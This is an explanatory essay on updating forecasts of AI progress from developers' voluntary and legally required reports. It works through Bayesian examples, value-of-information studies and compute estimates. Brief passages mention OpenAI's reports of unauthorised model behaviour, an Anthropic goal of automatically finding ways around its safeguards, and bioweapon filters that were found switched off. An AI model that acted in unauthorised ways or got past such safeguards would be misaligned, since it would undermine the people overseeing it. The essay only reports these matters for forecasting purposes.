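# Updating forecasts from the periodic reports of AI developers

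## What AI developers report, and when

Developers of advanced AI systems, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, publish recurring reports about their own work. The reports cover how much of a company's research its models do, how it uses its computing power, how dangerous it judges its models to be and, less regularly, its revenue. Forecasters of AI progress use them because outsiders have few other sources of information about a developer between product releases. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Forecasters update by revising their estimates when a report arrives, and the size of the revision depends on what they believed beforehand and how informative the report is.

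Forecasters may not know when a developer will next report. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI described how coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, had changed its researchers' work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it argued that developers should have to track publicly how far AI is speeding up the development of its own successors. OpenAI said it planned to remain transparent even without such a requirement, but gave no date for its next report. That report came on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. It warned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

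Suppose that on 17 November a forecaster put a 20% probability on the claim that AI capabilities are advancing at least twice as fast as they did in 2024. The forecaster should now raise that number, because a doubled success rate is probably more likely when progress is fast than when it is slow. Whether to raise it to 25% or 60% is less clear, since a success rate can double without progress doubling, and OpenAI chose the measure and the date and graded its own work.

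### The reports and their cycles

The table lists the main reports as of late November 2026, with two kinds of required report at the bottom for comparison.

| Publisher and report | Subject | Promised cycle | Actual dates | Who checks it | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, metrics on the pace of development | AI's share of research work, oversight of agents, use of computing power | "Regularly", no date | 17 September 2026 | Anthropic; outside evaluators planned | Yes |
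| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Overall risk from its models | Every 3 to 6 months | February and 14 August 2026 | Anthropic; external review is an aim | Yes, under its own policy |
| Anthropic, Frontier Safety Roadmap | Safety goals | A target date for each goal | Running log, with entries in October 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, under its own policy |
| Anthropic, Public Benefit Report | Progress toward its charter | Yearly | 2026 | Anthropic; its trust adds a commentary | Yes, in this form |
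| Anthropic, Economic Index | How people use its models | "Ongoing", no date | 15 January 2026 and earlier editions | Anthropic | Yes |
| OpenAI, research acceleration | AI's role in its own research | Continued transparency, no date | 6 September and 18 November 2026 | OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI, incident reports | Unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour | "Regularly", no date | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | Yes |
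| Private developers, revenue statements | Usually a run rate | None | Irregular | No published audit | Yes |
| Listed US companies, quarterly accounts | Revenue, costs, investment | Quarterly, with a legal deadline | Every quarter | Outside accountants | No |
| Large developers, SB 53 summaries | Catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Every 3 months, or another agreed schedule | Not public | A California state office receives them | No |

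None of the voluntary reports has a fixed calendar date, though Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest. Anthropic introduced them in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes as its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi says Anthropic promises a report every three to six months, but he calls the promise soft because Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

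So far Anthropic has kept to the interval. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February, and the first report came with it. The next appeared on 14 August, a little over five and a half months later, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian outlet iXBT. Counting from that date, a third report would fall between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. Forecasters would need to check the policy now in force before treating February as a deadline, because the policy had reached version 3.4 by July, and the contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes "coverage dates of risk reports" among the changes since the previous report. The company has lengthened an interval before. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of model evaluations three days after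 a three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) follows a yearly cycle, though the company names no month. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap, by contrast, each goal has its own date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes one such goal, an automated method for finding ways around the company's safeguards. Anthropic set the goal in February with a target of 1 January 2027 and marked it complete on 6 October. A forecaster can score a record like this without guessing when to check it.

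For the remaining reports, developers have promised regular publication at most. When Anthropic released its metrics on 17 September, Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that the company would publish them regularly, which could mean monthly or yearly. OpenAI had made a similar promise one day earlier about unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Scripps News reported that OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, together with a framework for reporting later ones, and called the effort voluntary because no industry-wide standard exists. The two research acceleration reports came 73 days apart, but one interval is too little to infer a cycle from. The Economic Index has had more editions, but in January Anthropic (2026) described the work only as measurement "on an ongoing basis".

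From here on, "scheduled disclosure" means a report whose date or cycle is known in advance, even if the developer decides its contents. The Risk Reports and the Public Benefit Report qualify. The September metrics qualify only loosely until Anthropic shows what it means by "regularly".

Some of the most informative releases are unscheduled. Anthropic published internal data on its own research in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, three months before it promised regular metrics. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on how well successive OpenAI models predict text before any later training, and used them to argue that developers should agree on a common limit to AI development. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) dates the release to 22 November. The newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,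 by thezvi, quotes him as writing that publication "took some consideration", since it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. When a company weighs such drawbacks and chooses when to publish, forecasters also have to consider why it chose that moment, which is less of a concern with scheduled disclosures.

Revenue statements by private companies are the least regular of all. They usually give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year rather than revenue earned over an actual year. A company may announce one alongside a funding round, as Anthropic did in September 2025, or an unnamed source may pass one to a reporter. Outsiders can't tell how often a company chose not to release a figure.

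The date of a report also differs from the date of its data. The August Risk Report covers the period to 15 July, so its contents were a month old on publication. The lag can be longer, and it can vary within a single release. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that Anthropic's September figure for the share of computing power going to safety came from one sample week, 13 to 20 July, while its figures on agents covered August. A forecaster who dates all of these figures 17 September will date the safety figure two months too late.

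### What the law requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission has long required companies listed in the United States to file public accounts for each of the first three quarters of their financial year, and an annual report after the fourth. Quarterly accounts are due within 40 or 45 days of the quarter's end, depending on the company's size. Independent accountants review the quarterly figures and audit the annual ones. This schedule may change, since President Trump called in September 2025 for half-yearly reports to replace quarterly ones.

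Developers can also move between the private and listed groups. In late November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* described Anthropic as a publicly traded company. If that is right, Anthropic's revenue belongs with the required reports from its listing onward, but its figures on research automation do not, because accounting rules don't require them.

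California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is closer to what forecasters of AI progress want. It took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

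The public cannot read the risk summaries. The Act provides for confidential submission, restricts access to staff who need the information and exempts the summaries from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on serious safety incidents, with the information pooled and the companies unnamed, but it does not have to report on the risk summaries. The quarterly summaries therefore give an outside forecaster almost nothing to update on. Anthropic's Risk Reports are not a substitute for these filings, since the company notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles SB 53 in separate documents.

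The Act does affect voluntary reports in one way, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A claim in a Risk Report therefore carries some legal exposure. A claim about the share of research that a model leads probably carries less, unless somebody can show that it was also about catastrophic risk.

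### The reported figure and the target quantity

Forecasters mostly use reported figures to estimate a target quantity, here usually the rate at which AI capabilities advance. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI had not shown 3.1 times more scientific output. OpenAI itself had written that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with these metrics.

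Informed people can interpret the same number very differently. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would need a productivity gain roughly ten times what the company had observed. The paper guessed that researchers working about five times faster would be enough.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reflect automation in practice. They propose metrics to track its extent and effects. Anthropic's September release is a partial step toward such metrics. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. A lower figure next year could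 therefore reflect an agreement between companies, even if the models' abilities had not changed.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A prior is the probability that a forecaster gives a hypothesis before a report arrives, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

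posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(report | hypothesis true) ÷ P(report | hypothesis false)

The forecaster who held 20% on 17 November had odds of 1 to 4. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forecaster judges that OpenAI would have published a doubled success rate with probability 0.6 if capabilities were advancing at least twice as fast as in 2024, and with probability 0.3 if they were not. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the forecast rises to about 33%. If the second probability were 0.5, the ratio would be 1.2 and the forecast would rise to only 23%. If the two probabilities were equal, the forecast would stay at 20% even if the report had a striking headline.

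The "report" in the formula is the event that OpenAI published this figure. Replacing that event with the statement that agents actually succeed 46% of the time ignores how the figure came to be public.

The rule also helps sort out disagreements between forecasters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the resulting report moved many people toward shorter timelines, but that he made only minor updates because he had made the major ones earlier. Forecasters can update by different amounts without disagreeing about the evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 2, a forecaster at 20% gains 13 percentage points, while one at 90% gains fewer than 5. He adds that a large update shows an earlier mistake in estimation. That seems too strong, because a forecaster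 with a reasonable estimate of 20% has to move a long way when strong evidence comes in.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI handles real research work far less well than influential forecasts had projected, and that the gap is growing. For him, a published improvement can count as evidence against rapid progress because the rapid forecasts had implied a bigger one. His likelihood ratio for rapid progress is then below 1, while other readers put it above 1. Settling who is right requires knowing what each hypothesis predicted for that figure, and how confidently.

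### Noise, selection and unverified content

Three defects can pull a likelihood ratio away from the value it would have if the report were exact, complete and checked.

Noise is error with no preferred direction. For example, Anthropic's compute figure covers only one week in July, so a large training run that happened to start that Monday, or end the Friday before, could shift the share going to safety with no change in the company's priorities. When a figure varies a lot by chance, a high value is fairly likely under either hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio moves toward 1. A regular series of reports reduces this problem by providing more data.

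Selection means that whether a developer publishes a result depends on what the result is. Suppose a company tracks five internal measures and publishes only those that have doubled. Using the invented numbers from before, and treating the measures as independent, the chance that at least one doubles is 99% if progress is fast and 83% if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.2. Publishing results selected this way every quarter does not fix the problem. OpenAI's November report looks better than the worst case because it includes weak results, such as a 25% success rate at writing code for the systems that run the company's models, alongside strong ones.

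Anthropic's August Risk Report is a clearer example. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge the report's honesty. According to the iXBT article, the model wrote that the report was mostly candid but entirely omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters, which is more than they usually know. Redaction, the removal of non-public information before release, can also leave out informative material, even when the motive is ordinary confidentiality. Anthropic's policy allows redaction of details about training methods and the organisations it works with.

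The third defect is that nobody independent has verified the published statement. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but observes that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the company's board, has had the power to request external review of a Risk Report. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to what its employees have.

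A report can omit a risk without anyone lying. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fault. The February Risk Report came out during that period and did not treat those platforms as a source of risk, because Anthropic had not yet found the fault. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed the fault and also raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A forecaster who correctly read the February report as sincere would still have been wrong about the filters.

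## Forecasting the report before it arrives

On 5 November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks". He also promised an account of where Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Before the analysis came out, forecasters could write down what it would probably contain and how each possible result would change their estimate of the target quantity.

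### Predicting the figure

A predictive distribution lists the values that a figure might take, with a probability for each. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Suppose a forecaster puts 30% on the hypothesis that AI progress is accelerating and wants to prepare for the next report of this share. The forecaster asks how probable each range of values would be if the hypothesis were true, and how probable if it were false. The probabilities below are invented.

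| Next reported share | Probability if accelerating | Probability if not | Overall probability | Estimate after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 7% |
| 25% to 35% | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.325 | 14% |
| 35% to 45% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.245 | 43% |
| Above 45% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.205 | 66% |

The "overall probability" column is the predictive distribution. Each entry is the average of the two probabilities before it, weighted 30% and 70%, so the first entry is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.225. The last column comes from Bayes' rule.

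The middle of this distribution is about 33%. If Anthropic then reports 30%, Claude's share has grown from 26%, but by less than the forecaster expected. The surprise (the reported figure minus the forecast) is about −3 percentage points, and the forecaster lowers the probability that progress is accelerating from 30% to 14%. Without the table, the forecaster might well have taken the growth as a reason to raise that probability.

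A figure can also surprise one person far more than another. METR estimated in November that AI capabilities were advancing about 1.9 times as fast as in an earlier period. thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. If these numbers measure the same thing, which isn't certain, METR's estimate was at least 0.6 above Greenblatt's forecast but at most 0.4 above Anthropic's figure.

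The table is crude near the boundaries between its ranges. A reported share of 34% would give an estimate of 14%, while 36% would give 43%, though such similar reports should lead to similar estimates. Narrower ranges or a smooth curve for each hypothesis would help. The size of the update depends on both the size of the surprise and how much of it could be noise. The possible noise determines the gain, which is the fraction of the surprise that passes into the new estimate.

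### The average of the possible estimates

Before the report arrives, the probability-weighted average of the possible new estimates in the table's last column must equal the present estimate. Statisticians put this as "the expected posterior equals the prior."

The proof takes one step. Call a share above 35% high and any other share low. If progress is accelerating, the figure will be either high or low, so the probability of acceleration is the sum of two parts:

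P(accelerating) = P(accelerating and high) + P(accelerating and low)

Each part equals the probability of the result multiplied by the probability of acceleration given that result. Therefore:

P(accelerating) = P(high) × P(accelerating | high) + P(low) × P(accelerating | low)

The left side is the prior, and the right side is the weighted average of the two posteriors.

The rows of the table add up to a 0.8 probability of a high figure if progress is accelerating and 0.3 if it is not. The forecaster starts with a 30% estimate that progress is accelerating, so the overall probability of a high figure is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for a low one. A high figure would raise the estimate to 0.24 ÷ 0.45, or 53%, and a low one would reduce it to 0.06 ÷ 0.55, or 11%. The weighted average of the two new estimates is 0.45 × 53.3% + 0.55 × 10.9% = 30%, the same as the starting estimate.

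A report that everyone expects should therefore not change anyone's forecast. If a high figure were certain, the average would have only one term, so the estimate after seeing that figure would have to be 30%. A nearly certain figure can raise the estimate only slightly, because the posterior after a result cannot exceed the prior divided by the probability of that result. A figure that the forecaster thought 95% likely can raise an estimate of 30% to at most 31.6%.

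Anthropic's promised analysis is at least partly a case of this kind, because McCandlish had already said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A forecaster who believed him should have updated on 5 November, and should update only a little more if Anthropic's analysis gives a factor close to METR's. A factor of 1.2 or 3 would call for a larger update.

The rule also excludes drift that the forecaster can predict. Someone who is at 30% today and expects to be at 50% on average after the next report already has reasons for 50%, and should move there now. The forecaster can still know the likely direction of the next move. A forecaster at 30% may see a 90% chance of rising to 33% and a 10% chance of falling to 3%, which average 30%. A run of small rises in someone's estimates is therefore weak evidence of an error. The reported figure may also follow a trend. Claude's share of research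 could grow in every edition for two years, and a forecaster whose predictive distribution already included that growth would have no reason to raise the estimate each time.

### How far to expect to move

Although the possible moves in the forecast average to zero, the average of their squares is positive. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that this average equals the amount by which the forecaster expects their uncertainty to fall.

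Let p be the estimate before the report and q the estimate after it. Augenblick and Rabin define movement as (q − p)². They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Their identity is:

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

To derive it, subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the movement and simplify:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

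The forecaster knows p before the report, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. The average of p − q is zero, because the expected posterior equals the prior. The right side therefore averages to zero, so the two quantities on the left are equal on average.

The two-result example confirms it:

| Result | Probability | Estimate after | Movement | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High figure | 0.45 | 53.3% | 0.054 | 0.249 |
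| Low figure | 0.55 | 10.9% | 0.036 | 0.097 |
| Weighted average | | 30% | 0.045 | 0.165 |

Uncertainty before the report was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. On average the report reduces it to 0.165, and this reduction of 0.045 equals the average movement. The two need not be equal for any single report. A high figure would leave this forecaster less certain, because it would push the estimate close to 50%.

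For a series of reports, the expected movements add up. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019 version) shows that if forecasters eventually learn the truth, their total expected movement equals their initial uncertainty, however the evidence is spread out. For a forecast that starts at 30%, the total is 0.21. The report in the example accounts for about a fifth of that, which is a lot for one voluntary statement by an interested company. A forecaster who expects that much movement from every quarterly edition is probably exaggerating what the editions can show. Researchers can use the same equality to test whether real forecasters move too much or too little.

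The 2019 version has a counterpart for forecasters who track a number instead of a probability. The expected squared change in their estimate must equal the expected fall in its variance, a measure of spread. Suppose a forecaster estimates an acceleration factor, the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, at 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the forecaster expects a report to cut the standard deviation to 0.3, the variance will fall from 0.16 to 0.09. The forecaster should then expect a squared change of 0.07, which means a typical move of about 0.26 up or down. A forecaster who expects the estimate to stay near 1.6 cannot consistently expect that gain in precision.

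### Writing conditional forecasts in advance

A conditional forecast has the form "if the figure is above x, my estimate becomes y". Experimental evidence supports settling y in advance. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most figures from AI developers are weak evidence about the overall rate of progress, so on publication day forecasters are more likely to change their estimates too much than too little.

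The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the report, the figure, its definition and the period it will cover, and set the hypothesis and the present estimate beside them.
2. Divide the possible values into ranges, and add an entry for a report that omits the figure or changes its definition.
3. Write down how probable each entry is if the hypothesis is true, then how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Each set must add up to 1.
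4. Calculate the posterior for every entry with Bayes' rule.
5. Save the table with a date. When the report arrives, use the matching entry, and record the reason for any departure from it.

Forecasters who skip the third step and write the posteriors down directly should check them against the expected-posterior rule. Suppose a forecaster at 30% plans to move to 60% if the figure is high and 25% if it is low, and gives a high figure a 45% chance. The average is 0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 25%, or about 41%, so either the present 30% is too low or one of the planned responses is wrong. Here the forecaster has probably given too little thought to the low figure, which should count against acceleration about as heavily as the high figure counts for it.

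Disappointing results are easy to neglect because they tend to look like nothing happening. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which people worried about AI risk and sceptics looked for questions that would change their minds. One question was whether AI would show a set of dangerous capabilities. A positive answer would have moved the sceptics, but a negative answer would also have made the worried group less worried, because years of progress would have passed without those capabilities appearing.

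Writing conditional forecasts can introduce bias. Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) found in an experiment that people who thought through several possible signals in advance departed significantly from Bayes' rule, partly because hypothetical signals seemed less informative to them. A forecaster working in advance may therefore plan updates that are too small. Forecasters seem better protected if they write down probabilities for the evidence and use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, though this can't help if the imagined figure already seems less informative than it is when they write those probabilities.

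### Choosing which figures deserve a forecast

Developers publish far more figures than anyone can prepare for. A figure's value of information is the amount the forecaster's estimate would change after learning it, averaged over the possible results. One measure of this is the expected movement just calculated, which was 0.045 for the high or low share.

By this measure, dramatic figures usually score low. Suppose a certain result has a probability of 2% if progress is accelerating and 0.1% if it is not. Seeing it would raise the forecaster's probability of acceleration from 30% to about 90%, but the chance of seeing it is below 1%, so its expected movement is only 0.0024. By the same measure, preparing for the ordinary share is nearly twenty times as useful.

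McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used value of information to find good questions about AI risk. A conditional tree starts from an outcome that people care about and branches through earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The outcome here was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. In interviews, the researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) which plausible events would greatly change their estimates, then turned the answers into 75 questions that could later be settled.

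Eight superforecasters who were sceptical of the risk then rated the questions. They first spent about a minute on each, giving the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. The researchers used these answers and other selection rules to cut the list to 13 questions, and the superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each. For comparison, they also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

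McCaslin and colleagues measured a question's value of information with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They divided it by the highest score any question could have for a given person, which gives the share of that person's uncertainty that the answer should remove on average. A version of Augenblick and Rabin's identity also holds for this measure.

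Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Even the best question removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction on average. By the same measure, learning the invented share of Claude-led research would remove about 18% of the uncertainty about acceleration. Acceleration is a nearer target than extinction, so some gap is reasonable, but a forecaster who gets 18% for one published figure should check whether the two sets of probabilities are too far apart.

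One of the questions, whether revenue from deep learning (the technique behind current AI systems) would double every two years before 2030, resembles something that developers report. The superforecasters gave this a 33% chance, and on average a yes would have multiplied their estimated risk of extinction by 2.5. The question ranked second among their questions for 2030. The experts, who were already far more worried, would have multiplied their estimate by only 1.2. A revenue figure may therefore deserve much more preparation from some people than from others.

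The rankings are fragile. None of the differences in average score between the superforecasters' questions was statistically significant. The top question for 2030 concerned AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their money, voting or housing, and its score averaged 3.6% largely because of one superforecaster. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. These numbers are coherent, because 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, which means half of this person's probability of extinction came from cases where the event happens. Rare results are worth preparing for when they account for much of the probability of the outcome.

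The study also shows how hard the task is. Many participants' first answers implied that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, and the survey had to prompt them to revise. Nobody yet knows whether their conditional forecasts are accurate, because the earliest questions run to 2030. The public can try the same exercise in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where FRI pairs the extinction question with four of its most informative indicators.

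Someone preparing for a developer's report has an easier job, because the figure arrives within months. The quick first round is worth copying, because the superforecasters' one-minute answers broadly resembled their later ones. A minute per figure may be enough to pick the two or three that deserve a full table. Colleagues who stood in for the experts in the first round had to guess what the experts would find informative, and their choices did not match what the experts later valued.

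### Evidence the forecaster had not imagined

These calculations all assume that the forecaster has listed every kind of result that might arrive. Within a week of McCandlish's announcement, Anthropic published a result that few people had probably listed.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. A forecaster preparing on 6 November could sensibly have planned for Anthropic to measure its progress and find the threshold either met or not met. A finding that it was met looked quite possible, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the day before, called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

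Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to state that it had met the threshold. Anthropic drew this conclusion from its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not from observations of current ones. In a document about its newest released model, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns the direction of the company's research and the other a single model.

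Neither of the two planned results fits. Using the entry for "threshold met" would probably overstate the evidence, because the forecaster chose that entry's probabilities with a measurement in mind. Anthropic's expectations are still some evidence, since the company can see unreleased models that outsiders can't. But a company about to sell shares may also want to disclose an expected risk early, whether or not progress has accelerated yet. The forecaster has to estimate new probabilities after seeing the result, and so faces the temptations that preparation was supposed to remove.

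An entry for "anything else" helps a little. The forecaster might give it a 10% probability and leave the estimate for that case at 30%, which keeps the average correct. But the 30% is only a placeholder. When something unexpected arrives, the forecaster should replace the placeholder with a considered judgement, preferably before reading what others have concluded.

The forecaster may also need to replace the hypotheses. A company that expects its research pace to double soon but has not yet observed the doubling doesn't clearly fit either "progress is accelerating" or "progress is not accelerating". The forecaster would have to split the second hypothesis and divide its 70% between the parts before asking what the prospectus implies. They can't use the expected-posterior rule to make that division, because they had never assigned the new hypothesis a prior.

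## From the reported figure to the quantity being forecast

The earlier table for Claude's share of research used invented probabilities. To replace them with considered ones, a forecaster needs an account of how the target quantity produces the number that a developer publishes. Statisticians call this a measurement model, and a simple one has three parts:

reported figure = f(target quantity) + definition bias + noise

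The function f describes how the figure would depend on the target quantity if the developer measured exactly what the forecaster is trying to predict. Definition bias is the error that results when the developer counts something else, such as all the hours that agents run instead of only the hours in which they do useful work. A longer series of reports averages out the noise but does not reduce this bias.

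Comparing two editions of the same report helps because a constant bias cancels out of the change between them. Many of these figures grow by multiples, so it makes sense to apply the model to their logarithms, where a constant bias means the figure is off by a constant factor. For example, a company that always overcounts its chips by 20% still reports the right growth rate. But if the company changes its definition between editions, forecasters can easily mistake the effect of the new definition for progress.

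Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many test scores into one capabilities index, which has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. In its November report, OpenAI used its own version of the index, built partly from company tests, and measured a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI acknowledged that its models score higher on its own version than on the original, as iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

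Suppose a forecaster is considering whether the true rate is 14 or 21 points a year. The forecaster guesses that OpenAI's choice of tests adds 2 points, and so expects a reported figure of 16 or 23. If the remaining error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a reported figure of 16.4 is more than 200 times as probable under a true rate of 14 as under a true rate of 21. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it is only about 4 times as probable. The same report can therefore be very strong or moderate evidence against acceleration, depending on how accurate the forecaster guesses the index is.

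### From electrical power to a training run

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years in terms of electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The last column below is the ratio of the two.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
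|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917,000 |

OpenAI's power grew 9.5 times from 2023 to 2025, while its computing capacity grew faster, about 17 times, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI did not disclose the computing figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that it depends on an assumption about which chips OpenAI used in each year. A forecaster who multiplied the 2025 power figure by the 2023 computing capacity per watt would get fewer than a million H100-equivalents, a little over half of Epoch's estimate.

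Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. As a check, its researchers divided the $16 billion that the press reported OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible rental prices and reached a broadly similar total. If the fleet averaged about 1.06 million H100-equivalents over the year, halfway between the two year-end estimates, $16 billion comes to about $1.70 per chip-hour.

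The interval does not account for uncertainty about which chips to count as OpenAI's. Microsoft and Amazon also run OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI's power figure presumably leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that including Microsoft's share might add around 25% to the total, and at most 50%. An extra 25% would raise the central estimate to the top of the interval. Someone forecasting demand for OpenAI's models would include these chips, while someone forecasting its research would leave them out because OpenAI doesn't control them.

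Most forecasters who ask about compute want to know about research and training. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers, and that research had a higher share in 2024. If that earlier share was two-thirds (an invented figure), research compute grew 3.4 times in 2025 while the total grew 4.5 times. Epoch also estimated that most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce released models.

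The table below converts the estimate into one for a single final training run lasting 90 days. The first row and the 50% come from Epoch, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Central value | Range | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips (H100-equivalents) | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Share for research and training | 50% | 40% to 60% | 1.5 |
| Share of that for one final run | 20% | 10% to 40% | 4 |
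| Share of peak speed achieved | 37% | 30% to 45% | 1.5 |

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so the central values give a training run of about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the four errors are independent, the range is about 2 × 10^26 to 10^27, a factor of 5. Learning the exact number of chips would reduce that factor only to 4.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the third row. A new power figure from OpenAI would therefore barely help someone forecast the size of its next training run, though it would help a lot in forecasting the growth of its total capacity.

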